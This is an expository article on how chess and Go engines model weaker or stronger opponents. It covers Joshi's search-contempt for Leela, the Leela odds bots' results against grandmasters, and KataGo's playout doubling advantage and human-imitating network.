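The match has a flaw even as a comparison of two ways to weaken an engine. Joshi takes the 70 points as a measure of the quality of each method's self-play games. But the search-contempt player's opponent often chose moves at random in the match and rarely does so in self-play, so the assumption of a weak opponent was closer to the truth in the match. Some of the lead may come from traps that worked only because the other side was choosing moves at random. A fairer test would match both players against the same third engine, or have a much stronger engine count the errors in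 the two sets of self-play games. Joshi has put the games online, so anyone could make the second comparison.

Search-contempt does not replace temperature altogether. Self-play games are of little use for training if they repeat each other, so Joshi measured how long they stayed identical. At the high temperature, all 100 games had diverged by move 4. At the low temperature, most had diverged by move 20 and all by move 30. N_scl had little effect on when the games diverged. Joshi therefore proposes using temperature for variety early in the game, and then adjusting N_scl until the ratio is near 1.

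### What a network would learn from such games

The argument for training on these games is that too many draws make poor training data. The network learns to predict results, and if 95 games in 100 are drawn, it can be right 95% of the time by always predicting a draw. Joshi says that training needs roughly equal numbers of wins, draws and losses, and therefore aims for a ratio of decisive games to draws of 1, but an equal three-way split would give a ratio of 2. The paper offers no evidence that either value is best, and the measure is useless in games such as Go, where draws are rare.

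A better argument is that search-contempt adds positions the network misjudges to the training data, which contains only positions that occur on the board. An ordinary search that looks at d6 finds the refutation and plays the rook move, so the network never trains on the position it had misjudged by 0.8 of a point. Search-contempt plays d6, Black replies, and the network trains on that position using the result of the game. Once the network has learned it, five visits will be enough to show that d6 is bad, and the search will look for another error. Joshi compares this to the network attacking its own weaknesses and hopes that it would also protect against adversarial opponents like those that have beaten Go programs.

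The method can find only errors that a longer search corrects. If the network is still wrong about a position after 1,000 visits, search-contempt cannot distinguish that position from one the network evaluates correctly.

There is also a problem with what the network would learn about its own moves, because its priors are trained on all the visit counts at the root, not just the move played. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) both describe this training target, the second for Leela.

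Suppose search-contempt gives d6 600 of its 1,000 visits. Training would then raise the network's prior for d6 towards 60 per cent, though the move loses. High temperature doesn't have this defect, because it acts after the search. An engine that plays a bad move at random still records the most visits for the good move. The weaker, high-temperature games may therefore be better for teaching the network which move to choose, and a lead of 70 Elo in play doesn't show which set of games is better for training.

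The problem may partly correct itself. Once the network values the position after d6 correctly, search-contempt will stop choosing d6, and later games will lower its prior again. A trainer could also use search-contempt to choose the moves and a separate ordinary search to supply the visit counts, which would take about twice the compute. The paper discusses neither possibility.

The game results are also imperfect training targets. If White loses after d6, the training procedure marks every earlier position in the game as lost for White, including the level position where White had a good rook move. Temperature causes the same problem, but its random mistakes are spread over all kinds of positions, while search-contempt makes its mistakes where a tempting trap exists. The network might therefore learn to undervalue positions that offer the player many such traps.

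*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) pursues the same goal without making the players misjudge each other. Its method looks through finished games and the search tree for positions that the current network has not yet mastered, and starts new self-play games from them. A position like the one after d6 could reach the training data this way, although neither side would choose to play into it.

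### The claim about cost

Joshi estimates that AlphaZero's 44 million training games cost tens of millions of dollars. He suggests in the paper that search-contempt could reduce this to hundreds of thousands of games and tens of thousands of dollars, which would put training within reach of a single consumer graphics card. In an earlier write-up, Joshi stated that the method can reduce the cost significantly, but in the paper he describes this only as a possibility.

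Joshi did not train a network on search-contempt games. The estimate is based on networks that volunteers have made for odds games, in which Leela starts without a piece. It took only about 200,000 games to change the engine's strength and style noticeably, and Joshi expects a similar number to be enough for ordinary chess.

The odds networks are a poor guide to that. Kaufman, who tunes and runs the programs that use them, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the number of training games stays manageable because training begins from an already strong network, and that starting from scratch would take millions. The games were also typically played by a Leela network against networks that imitate human players, so one side really was weaker. The success of that training is therefore no evidence about games in which two equal players underestimate each other.

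Joshi's own sketch of a training schedule also begins with the best existing network, at 1,000 visits and an N_scl of 5. About every 3,000 games, the trainer would update the network and reset N_scl to bring the ratio back to about 1. N_scl would rise until it settled after around 30,000 games. The trainer would then double the number of visits and repeat the process.

Joshi calls the figures speculative, and N_scl may not move in the expected direction. If training corrects the network's errors, an opponent with five visits should make fewer of them. Fewer traps would then look attractive, draws would become more common, and N_scl would have to fall to restore the ratio. N_scl would have to rise if the network instead learned to play riskier moves, as it might if its priors came to reflect the visit counts for moves like d6.

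### Since the paper

Search-contempt was used outside research before the paper appeared. Kaufman announced in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* (2025) that the programs playing odds games against humans online had adopted it on the night of 26–27 February. The opponents in those games really are weaker. A later variant restores some ordinary search at the opponent's turns to prevent blunders.

In August 2025, amjshl submitted the code to the main Leela project, along with a negative form of the setting. The code did not reach that year's official releases. Leela Chess Zero's release notes for version 0.32.0 (*github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.0*) list four search algorithms that users can choose between, and search-contempt is not one of them. The notes for version 0.32.1 (*github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.1*) don't mention it either. Version 0.32.1 came out in November 2025 and was still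 the latest stable release a year later.

The odds programs and the main engine have largely separate developers. The odds programs started from the regular project's engine and networks, but their programming and network training are independent of it, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Success in odds games therefore doesn't mean that Leela's main team has tried search-contempt for its own training.

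By December 2026, no one had published a network trained on search-contempt self-play, and apparently no one had independently repeated the self-play measurements. A direct test would train two copies of one network with the same amount of computation, one on high-temperature games and the other on search-contempt games, and then play them against each other using ordinary search.

Such a test might well show no gain from either method, because a strong network is hard to improve by self-play. Leela's developers, as Jung (2026) relays in *Lc0 Status Update*, had put their large BT4 network back into the self-play loop in several ways, but every attempt only brought it back to its previous strength. They were considering a "blunderbase" that would analyse positions automatically for use in training, which would be another way to find positions a network gets wrong.

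## Odds chess: the same methods against opponents who really are weaker

In Joshi's self-play games, each engine assumed an opponent with five visits but faced one with 1,000. In odds chess, the assumption of a weak opponent is roughly true. The stronger player, or odds-giver, starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen, and a fair handicap gives both players the same chance. The odds-giver usually starts in a position that loses against correct play, so it can score only if the opponent makes mistakes.

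According to Joshi, before 2023 even the best engines could not consistently win at these odds against players rated above 2000, the level of a good club player. Volunteers have since used Leela to build a family of programs that give odds to people on the chess site Lichess. By December 2025 these programs had played more than a million games and beaten some of the world's best players.

### Why assuming an equal opponent fails

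In a lost position, a failed trap makes almost no difference to the result, so a trap is worth setting even if the opponent will rarely fall for it. Overestimating the opponent is therefore a worse mistake here than underestimating it, because it means giving up the only chances there are.

An engine with the standard search does give them up. In an invented example, the engine is a queen down and can either exchange rooks or retreat a knight to keep the pieces on the board. Against an equal, it would score 1.5 per cent after the exchange and 0.5 per cent after the retreat. Against a club player, it would score 3 per cent after the exchange and 20 per cent after the retreat. The search assumes an equal opponent, so the engine exchanges rooks. A few more choices like this lead to a simple endgame in which the club player has nothing difficult left to do.

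*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows a knight retreat of this kind from one of the odds programs, and comments that an opponent of Leela's strength would probably have punished it. The programs also aim for unusual pawn structures that few people have experience with. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, likewise found that in odds chess, keeping the tension matters more than playing the best moves.

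In a position from a match with grandmaster Awonder Liang, Black could either give up a rook or move the king and allow a checkmate that began with a sacrifice. Brunetti (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, preferred to give up the rook, which at least avoided an immediate mate. Kaufman replied that anyone would take the rook, but even a grandmaster might miss the mate. Minimax has no basis for Kaufman's preference for the king move, because both moves lose.

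The first of the Lichess programs, in November 2023, used Leela's contempt setting. It gave knight odds, with the opponent's rating set to 2800 and Leela's to 3300, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that play got worse quickly as more pieces were removed, and that the regular networks seemed to evaluate positions as if missing bishops were still on the board. Contempt adjusts a network's evaluations for a weaker opponent, but it can't correct evaluations that are already wrong.

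### When more search makes the engine weaker

Joshi tested ordinary search and search-contempt at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Visits per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Ordinary search did better with 800 visits than with 100, but with 20,000 it did only slightly better than with 100, because its simulated opponent also improves with more visits. If half of 20,000 visits go through a trap move, the simulated opponent has 10,000 visits to find the refutation, and the search then rejects the trap. Leela then plays much like a normal engine, which works poorly when it is a queen down.

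In ordinary search, the number of visits sets both the player's own strength and the strength it assumes in its opponent. An odds-giver needs to play strongly while assuming a weak opponent. Before search-contempt, the developers compromised by capping visits at about 800 for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. The cap was lowest for the largest handicap, where an evenly matched opponent is weakest.

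Search-contempt separates the two strengths by freezing the opponent's replies after N_scl visits while the player's own moves keep improving. If the percentages in the table are total scores, its lead over ordinary search was about 110 Elo at 100 visits, 160 at 800 and nearly 450 at 20,000. Comparing each method at its best setting is fairer and gives a lead of about 370 Elo, though search-contempt used 25 times as many visits.

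Joshi doesn't name the opponent or give the number of games. If there were no draws, it would take about 170 games at each setting to show that the fall from 35 to 25 per cent was not chance. But the developers' caps suggest they had seen the same decline in their own programs. Joshi puts the gain from search-contempt against people online at about 150 Elo. In *LeelaQueenOdds*, notune, who trained one queen-odds network, puts it at 200.

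### Training on games between unequal players

The developers had also made the program expect mistakes by training its network on games in which one side makes them. For this they needed an opponent that makes mistakes like a person's. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* describes a network trained only on Lichess games to predict the move a person would play. Maia predicts the exact move up to 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 43 per cent for versions of Leela and 38 per cent for Stockfish.

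To generate training games, a Leela network always plays White and starts a piece down against Maia or a similar network. Kolby Mcgowan, who has generated many of these games, explains in Kaufman's thread that the network learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other. Its priors favour strong moves for White and human moves for Black, and its value predicts the result of a game between two such players. If the colours alternated, the network would learn a mixture of both kinds of play for each side.

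The queen-odds network therefore evaluates the starting position without White's queen as equal, and notune warns that the network is unlikely to work for normal chess or analysis. Its values already reflect how hard a position is for a person, so the odds programs no longer need contempt. They also need fewer visits to choose a reasonable move, and they play better with several pieces missing.

These networks can only give odds as White, so when Leela plays Black, the program has to swap the colours before it passes the position to the network. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, cites a survey of queen-odds games with three minutes a player plus two seconds a move. A person needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even when Leela was White, but only 2607 when it was Black. Most of that gap may come from the advantage of moving first, which Leela Chess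 Zero estimates at about 100 Elo in odds chess.

Training on unequal games does not by itself prevent the decline with more search. Priors only influence which moves PUCT explores first, and as visits accumulate at Black's turns, the search still shifts from the reply a human would play to the best reply. Freezing the visit counts early keeps the simulated replies close to human play, so the two methods work well together.

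### Blunders and self-refutation

notune recommends 15,000 visits and an N_scl of 40 when Leela is White, and 12,000 visits and an N_scl of 32 when Leela is Black and so slightly worse off. Kaufman describes 40 as the estimated level of a fair opponent at queen odds, and says the program has to assume rather weak play to win. The assumed strength thus depends on the handicap rather than the actual opponent, so it is too low for a very strong player and too high for a beginner.

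One user complained that the queen-odds program sometimes blundered in a single move, even right out of the opening, and Kaufman thought the low limit of 40 visits was the likely cause. If the network gives a crushing reply such a low prior that it gets only one of the first 40 visits, the search will keep treating that reply as a one-in-forty chance, even though a human opponent may see it at once.

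Mcgowan's variable search-contempt is meant to prevent these blunders by splitting the visits at the opponent's turns. Some visits go to an ordinary PUCT search, which can still find a strong reply, and the rest follow the frozen counts. The share following the frozen counts rises as the search goes on.

But in December 2025, Mcgowan wrote in Kaufman's thread that the search "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying tricks. He didn't explain why this happens even though the ordinary visits become a smaller share of the total. One possible reason is that they become better at finding the refutation. Suppose a quiet defence is worth −0.60, while a trap averages −0.55 over the frozen replies and is worth −0.95 after the refutation. Early on, half the visits may be ordinary, but they haven't found the refutation, so the trap still averages about −0.55. Later, only a fifth are ordinary, but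 nearly all of them go to the refutation. The average is then

0.8 × (−0.55) + 0.2 × (−0.95) = −0.63

and the search switches to the quiet defence. The values of different moves in a lost position are often close together, so a small share of good replies can be enough to change the choice.

Mcgowan's idea for a remedy comes from an attack on the Go program KataGo. At each of the opponent's turns in the tree, the human-like network would run a separate search without access to the main search's results. This would prevent the simulated opponent from using refutations that only Leela has found. It would also take a lot of computation, since every such turn would need its own small search.

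The developers have also made the program search more visits once the opponent has made enough mistakes that the program's position is no longer objectively lost, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. A failed trap can then throw away a draw or a win, so accurate play matters again.

### Results against people

The table gives the odds programs' results. "15 + 10" means 15 minutes for each player plus 10 seconds a move.

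| Opponent | Missing piece | Time | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 + 10 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3 + 2 | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 3 + 2 | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50, from February 2025 | Rook | mostly 3 + 2 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 + 30 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
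| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen, for a knight | 3 + 1 | 14 points to 20 | 41% |

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports Leela's unofficial match with the grandmaster Lenderman. For comparison, the engine Komodo Dragon had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 games in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. Leela's match took place before search-contempt existed, so the result shows how much the specially trained network could do with ordinary search.

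Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, meant to play three games at knight odds but continued to sixteen in the hope of a second win. He still did better than earlier opponents from the world top 50, who had scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, without a win (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). In the rook-odds match, Nakamura also had the first move in eight of the fourteen games (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

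Most of these results come from blitz, where people make more mistakes because they are short of time. Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that such games prove nothing because careless errors are too easy at that speed, and asked for games of at least 30 minutes. Kaufman agreed that the programs would perform several hundred Elo worse at long time limits. He also said that people who lose at full queen odds have usually made a fairly obvious blunder.

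The Jerusalem event gives the best evidence on slow games. The players had 90 minutes each and competed for prize money at their chess club, while Leela played at blitz speed. At rook odds, Leela performed at a rating of 2321, compared with 2909 in blitz against the top-50 grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero estimates that people usually play about 500 Elo better at the slower speed, so the programs' ratings fall by somewhat more than that when people have time to think. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes a post reporting that grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading Leela 4–3 with one game left in a slow match at knight odds that January.

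Beating Leela still required very accurate play. Lichess gives each player an accuracy percentage based on how much their moves lower Stockfish's evaluation of their position. Nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92. Leela won through complicated tactics that a master can normally see with enough time, but they kept arising until the player missed one.

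The programs' fixed assumption about their opponent also affects draws. According to the Leela Chess Zero organisation, its program assumes an opponent strong enough to score 50 per cent at the given odds. If the opening goes well for the opponent, Leela rates a draw as a good result and often allows a repetition. Against a weaker player, Leela overestimates the opponent and gives up a game it would probably have won later. The organisation says this is why Leela performed better against titled players, at 2417, than against the whole field. The Jerusalem games don't support this explanation, since the titled players drew 5 of their 17 games and the others only 3 of 14, but these are small numbers.

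Players in the 2026 challenge noticed the same habit. They found draws by repetition fairly easy to get, but draws did not help them win the $300 that Kaufman offered to the first titled player with more wins than losses over 30 consecutive games. Leela played without its queen, and its opponents played without one knight. Leela Chess Zero reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, which were played with three minutes each and no added time, or an equivalent limit. Kaufman then allowed an extra second a move. Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize after a losing first day. Felix Xie came closest among the others, with 25 points to Leela's 32. A similar challenge with two knights missing opened on 21 March.

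### Against other engines

An opponent who doesn't make human mistakes should be much harder to trick. After Nakamura's rook-odds match, a forum user suggested that Leela's tricky style probably works less well against other engines. Kaufman disagreed. He wrote that the odds programs are far better than any normal engine at giving odds to a network trained on human games, and that their advantage is probably smaller but still clear against traditional engines. He gave no figures for the latter.

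He did explain why one part of the style, avoiding even exchanges, should work against any opponent. A side behind by 9 units of material to 8 is better off than one behind by 5 to 4. Some of the odds programs' advantage may therefore come from playing well with less material, and not from an assumption that the opponent will make mistakes.

Nobody seems to have published how much worse the programs do when the opponent is stronger than they assume. A test could have an odds program and regular Leela each give the same odds to the same traditional engine. Both would lose nearly every game to full-strength Stockfish at queen odds, so the test would need a much weaker engine or a much smaller handicap.

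## KataGo: training a network to play as the stronger or the weaker side

Leela's odds networks learned to play against weaker opponents by playing against imitations of people. KataGo, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaZero, learned to do so by playing games against itself in which one side searched less than the other. Because the same network played both sides, it also learned to play as the weaker side.

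In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White moves second and gets about seven points, called komi, as compensation. A stronger player can give a handicap by taking White and letting Black put several stones on the board first, or by giving Black extra points, called reverse komi.

### Training games with unequal search

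Lightvector, KataGo's main developer, described the method in *KataGo new run* in January 2020. In a small share of the training games, one side gets up to eight times as many visits per move as the other. That side also gives handicap stones or a large reverse komi, which keeps the result in doubt. An extra input indicates whether the network is choosing a move for the side with more visits or the side with fewer. The side with fewer visits still tries to find the best move, and makes more mistakes only because it searches less.

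The network's value output changes first, because the side with more visits wins more often than the position alone would suggest. According to lightvector, the network first learns how the new input relates to the results, then that the effect is larger in messy positions than in simple ones.

In an invented example, White is behind and can steer the game into a simple position or a messy one. The table gives White's chance of winning.

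| Position | Both search equally | White searches 8 times as much | White searches one-eighth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30% | 36% | 25% |
| Messy | 27% | 48% | 12% |

White prefers the simple position when both players search equally, but prefers the messy one when it searches eight times as much as Black, because Black is more likely to make mistakes there. Given that disadvantage, Black prefers the simple position, where it would win 64 per cent of games, compared with 52 per cent in the messy one.

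The values also affect the priors, because training moves the priors towards the visit counts from both sides' searches. The stronger side's search visits moves that complicate the game more often, while the weaker side's search favours moves that simplify it. Leela's contempt setting uses a formula to give sharp positions a similar bonus, but it does not change the priors.

### Exploit and defence in one network

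When one network plays both sides, any trick the stronger side learns also appears in the weaker side's training data. Suppose the network discovers an invasion that always succeeds against an opponent with 100 visits. The weaker side loses those games, so training lowers the value of positions that allow the invasion and raises the priors of moves that prevent it. Soon the weaker side can avoid the invasion with only 100 visits.

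The surviving strategies are general ones that work because the opponent searches less, not because it has a particular gap in its knowledge. KataGo's developer sees this as an advantage because specific exploits might not work against other opponents. The odds networks' training did not remove such exploits, because the human-like networks they played did not learn from their losses. Even KataGo's training removes only exploits that arise in self-play, and people have beaten the program with others.

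### Equal search, different inputs

KataGo's documentation defines the playout doubling advantage as a number d between −3 and +3. This number is given to the network to indicate that the current player has 2^d times as many playouts as the opponent. A value of +1 means twice as many, +3 means eight times as many and −3 means one-eighth as many.

During play, lightvector explains, KataGo searches as usual, with the same amount of search, and the setting changes only the network's outputs. If KataGo plays White at +3, the network receives +3 at White's turns in the tree and −3 at Black's. White looks for positions from which a strong player would beat a weak one, while the simulated Black looks for positions in which the weak player would hold on.

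The signs have to stay consistent throughout the tree. KataGo's *Bigger board sizes*, a page of release notes, describes a bug in version 1.4 that mixed them when the program also searched during its opponent's turns. The search then averaged values that treated a player as the stronger side with values that treated the same player as the weaker side, which greatly damaged its play.

The simulated Black therefore plays like someone who knows that White is stronger. In the earlier example, it would tend to choose the quiet reply over the sharp one. The opponent in search-contempt, whose replies are frozen, does not adjust its play for being the weaker side.

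lightvector did not expect the simulated Black to blunder more often than usual in such a search. Black's weakness affects only the network's forecast of the rest of the game from the point where the search stops. If White considers a trap and the search finds the refutation, White rejects the trap even at +3. The setting favours positions where mistakes are likely later, but it does not predict a particular mistake.

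### Inferring strength from the handicap

By default, KataGo works out the setting from the handicap. It assumes that it is stronger if it gives stones or plays with an unfavourable komi, and weaker if it receives stones or a favourable komi. The example configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, caps the setting at 0.045 for each point of the opponent's lead.

The first handicap stone is worth about 7 points and each additional stone about 14, so Black begins a three-stone game about 35 points ahead. The cap is then 35 × 0.045, or about 1.6, which corresponds to three times as much search. With five stones, Black leads by about 63 points and the cap is 2.8, or seven times as much search. In even games the setting is 0.

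This rule uses no information about the real opponent and, like the Leela odds programs, assumes the handicap is roughly fair. The release notes in KataGo's *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)* call the scaling "probably still far from optimal" and suggest adjusting it to the opponent and the time limit.

Users can also choose a fixed value. If two copies load the same file with a fixed +2, each assumes its opponent is weaker. Another option in the file ties the value to one colour. If the user ties +2 to White, the copy playing Black uses −2, so both assume White is stronger.

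The automatic rule does not change the scores that KataGo shows when people analyse games, but a fixed value does. One player asked lightvector whether the variations from a handicap game were useful for review. Lightvector replied that Black's moves in them are probably reasonable ways to protect a big lead against someone who reads and fights better, while an ordinary review shows what works best against an equally strong opponent.

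### What the weaker side gained

KataGo at first used the setting only when it gave handicap stones, and assumed an equal opponent when it received them. In March 2020, lightvector shared a test version that assumed a stronger opponent when it received stones. Vargo (2020), in *KataGo : How many stones ?*, ran the same handicap matches before and after the change. Black had 35 visits a move, which made it about as strong as a network from another program, Leela Zero, that Vargo considered professional level.

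| Match | Black's result when assuming an equal | Black's result when assuming a stronger opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 stones, White with 1,600 visits | 11 wins, 24 losses | 28 wins, 7 losses |
| 5 stones, White with 8,000 visits | 4 wins, 6 losses | 10 wins, 0 losses |

In the three-stone games, Black's score rose from 31 to 80 per cent, a gain of about 380 Elo. The gain is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain because each match had 35 games. Vargo replaced Black's whole program, so other differences between the versions may have contributed, though lightvector mentioned only this one.

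Black still underestimated White, because White had 46 times as many visits in the three-stone games and the setting only goes up to eight times. This partial correction was evidently enough to change many of Black's moves.

In Cutler and Staelin's simulations, the weaker player's misjudgement made no difference. Here it did a lot of harm, probably because Black had a lead to protect. Vargo suspected that Leela Zero played too passively when it received stones because it rated its lead as so large. If nearly every move seems to win, the search barely favours the safest one. When Black assumes a stronger opponent, its estimated chance of winning falls and the estimates for different moves spread further apart.

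These matches measured the setting's effect for the side receiving the handicap. According to the configuration file, the automatic rule greatly improves strength for the side giving the handicap, but the file includes no figures.

### When two copies disagree about who is stronger

Two copies of KataGo with the same number of visits are equally strong. The table shows what they assume about each other at different settings.

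| White's setting | Black's setting | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both think they are equal | Both correct |
| +3 | −3 | Both think White searches more | White underestimates, Black overestimates |
| +3 | +3 | Each thinks it searches more | Mutual underestimation |
| −3 | −3 | Each thinks the other searches more | Mutual overestimation |

Training included games between equals and games between plus and minus, in which the two sides really did have different numbers of visits. It never included plus against plus or minus against minus.

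Each copy's search is still internally consistent, because it always gives one colour a plus and the other a minus. But the forecasts are wrong because they are for a different game from the one being played. When both sides play as plus, White's network predicts the results of games in which Black searches one-eighth as much and tries to simplify, while the real Black searches as much as White and tries to complicate.

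As in the trap example, the final margins should vary more when both copies are set to plus, because both give up too many points to reach complicated positions, and less when both are set to minus, because both give up points to keep the game quiet. These lost points would show in the score only in a match against a third copy set to 0.

Nobody appears to have published a series of such games, or measured how much a plus or minus setting weakens KataGo in an even game between equals. In Joshi's chess experiment, underestimating the opponent by a factor of 20 hardly changed the number of draws, and KataGo's maximum is a factor of eight. But that experiment is only a loose guide, because KataGo's setting shifts the value of every position in the tree, so a smaller misjudgement might have a larger effect. Go games are also almost never drawn, so an experimenter would have to compare the spread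 of the final margins instead of counting draws.

*Opening study with KataGo*, by hakuseki, reviews the first 40 moves of one plus-against-plus game, played between two copies that each assumed a weaker opponent. Black also played as if the komi were 13 points and White as if it were 0, so each estimated the score as less favourable than it was, which is another reason to play aggressively.

The opening was ordinary for nine moves. By move 30, both sides had weak groups tangled together in the upper right corner. Even so, when hakuseki checked the moves with KataGo, he or she found only one slight mistake by Black, worth about 0.7 points. The copies evidently found fights that lost them few points, at least in the opening. A single unfinished review isn't enough to tell whether the later moves were as sound.

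It is unclear whether a second game is an example. In *KataGo plays a 3H game as black* (2020), lightvector showed a three-stone handicap game in which KataGo, as Black, repeatedly escalated the fighting against a copy of itself that searched far more. A reader asked whether both copies assumed they were stronger, but nobody answered.

### Aggressive and conservative styles

The first change lightvector noticed was that KataGo stopped opening handicap games by invading all four corners at the 3-3 point, a spot near the corner where a stone can quickly become safe. It still favored this invasion in even games. lightvector guessed that the move settles the corner too early and makes the game too easy for a weaker opponent. According to KataGo's release notes for version 1.3, the setting may make the program "even overplay a little".

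*katago's aggression strategy*, by the strong British amateur dhu163 (2021), gives the fullest description of how the aggressive version plays. It strengthens its own large areas so that the opponent can't easily live inside them, then waits and attacks any stone that comes near. It does not invade more. A lone stone there stays weak for a long time, which gives the opponent many chances to go wrong.

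The conservative version invades early, while it can still make its stones safe. It divides the board into small, familiar fights, settles each one with plain moves and tries to reach the endgame soon. It tries to save all its endangered stones, even if the opponent gets more points in return.

dhu163 found both extremes easier to learn from than the balanced version, whose games are full of half-finished fights. At the aggressive setting, the program sometimes refused to give way locally and let the opponent attack two of its weak groups at once. These are one player's impressions, and dhu163 did not say which values of the setting produced them. They do fit the training, in which the stronger side gains from keeping positions unsettled.

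### Too honest against weak players

KataGo's developer considers the overall effect fairly minor. The program still plays too "honestly" in handicap games and doesn't account for what weaker people find hard. The developer has no hard data but is fairly confident that top amateurs and professionals, whom KataGo would beat in even games, would do better than KataGo when giving much weaker players more than six stones.

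Part of the problem is that the weak side in training was never weak by human standards. Go ranks run from about 20 kyu for a near-beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan. lightvector thinks KataGo plays above high-dan level even with few visits. The network has therefore learned what a very strong player misses when it searches too little. People miss some of the same things, but a 10-kyu player also overlooks things that KataGo finds without any search.

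For a program meant to beat people at high handicaps, the developer advised starting with a better model of human play, trained on the millions of games available online.

### The human-imitating network

KataGo gained such a model in July 2024. According to the release notes for version 1.15.0, the new network learned from many human games to predict the moves of players of different ranks and periods. In one position, it predicts that a 20-kyu player will simply follow White's last move, a 1-dan player will attack the shape of White's stones, and a 9-dan player will strike at a specific weak point, which analysis confirms is one of the best moves.

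The program imitates players of the chosen rank most closely when it uses a single visit and picks its move at random according to the network's probabilities. With more visits, it solves tactical problems that those players would miss.

Users can also give Black and White different ranks. The network then predicts how the two would play when each knows the other is stronger or weaker. This is a human counterpart of the playout doubling advantage. According to the documentation, the predictions may become unreliable when the gap exceeds nine ranks. KataGo's *Extra Networks* says the network can also predict how people play in handicap games.

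The documentation also suggests a way to use these predictions against an opponent. At the opponent's turns in the tree, about 80 per cent of the visits follow the human network and the rest follow KataGo's own search, while at KataGo's turns the search works normally. The method resembles the variable search-contempt of the Leela odds programs, except that the weak replies come from the human network instead of an early stage of the search.

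Take the earlier trap, which gains 4 points if the opponent errs and loses 2 if not, and suppose that players of a certain rank find the refutation 30 per cent of the time. If KataGo's own search always finds it, the share of visits that go to the refutation is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1, or 44 per cent. The trap is then worth

0.56 × 4 − 0.44 × 2 = +1.36

and KataGo sets it. An ordinary search, at any setting of the playout doubling advantage, would approach −2 and reject it. The true average against these players is +2.2, so the mixture errs on the side of caution. A further setting reduces the visits to human moves that lose too much, which limits how far the program relies on gross blunders.

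The human network is less suitable for judging who is ahead. White is usually the stronger player in records of human handicap games, so the network's estimates of the result may favour White. That would help predict such games but mislead about the position itself. A related recipe applies human predictions to both sides but still uses KataGo's regular network to evaluate the positions at the end of each line.

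A different use of the network makes KataGo's own play more human. The program chooses each move with a probability proportional to

h × exp(u / 0.5)

where h is the human network's probability for the move and u is KataGo's evaluation of it. This is the logit rule with a precision of 2, except that it starts from human habits instead of treating all moves alike. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had found that a search anchored to human play can predict people's moves as accurately as imitation alone while playing much better. A model of this kind could represent strong opponents, whom the human network imitates less well without search.

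So far people seem to have used the network mostly for sparring and game review. The study program KaTrain, for example, added human-like opponents based on it. In the announcement thread, *KataGo v1.15.x*, one user suggested that it might help KataGo beat kyu players at higher handicaps. According to the documentation, the opponent-only method might not work well, or might work "too" well and backfire. No one appears to have published handicap results for it, and the releases listed in KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) mention no later change to the playout doubling advantage.

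## Assuming the opponent is stronger than it is

KataGo's minus setting is one of the few ways to make a program treat its opponent as stronger than itself. More often, a program overestimates a weaker opponent because the standard search assumes an equal. In Nicolet's matches against Stockfish 7, contempt added 33 Elo, which is a rough estimate of how much playing strength this assumption loses.

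Experiments that deliberately set the assumption too high are much rarer than experiments on underestimation.

### Negative contempt

The forum thread *Stockfish Contempt* gives the usual advice to set contempt to a negative number against stronger opponents, so that the engine favours draws. Under the oldest form of contempt, a setting of −50 makes a repetition score +50, so an engine that could play on at +30 repeats moves instead. This may be sensible against a much stronger opponent, who would probably overturn the advantage. Against an equal it wastes a small advantage, and against a weaker player possibly a win.

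Leela's contempt formula can also model a stronger opponent. Suppose a sharp position has a 30 per cent chance of a win and a 20 per cent chance of a loss, so its value is +0.10. If the user enters a rating deficit that makes k equal to −1, the chances become 15 and 38 per cent and the value falls to −0.23. A quiet position with 5 per cent wins and 5 per cent losses falls only from 0 to −0.03. Leela therefore chooses the quiet position, although the sharp one is better against an equal opponent.

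The Stockfish tests described earlier all used contempt values of zero or more. Nobody appears to have published a match in which negative contempt made an engine overestimate its opponent, or one in which both sides used it. Vargo's handicap games with KataGo come closest, but the opponent in those games really was stronger.

### When every move loses

In a lost position every move has the same minimax value, so a program that assumes perfect replies has no reason to avoid the move that makes its opponent's win easiest. Jansen (1990), in *Problematic Positions and Speculative Play*, notes that no move can turn a theoretically lost position into a draw. The exclamation marks chess writers give to good moves must therefore refer to psychology, not game theory.

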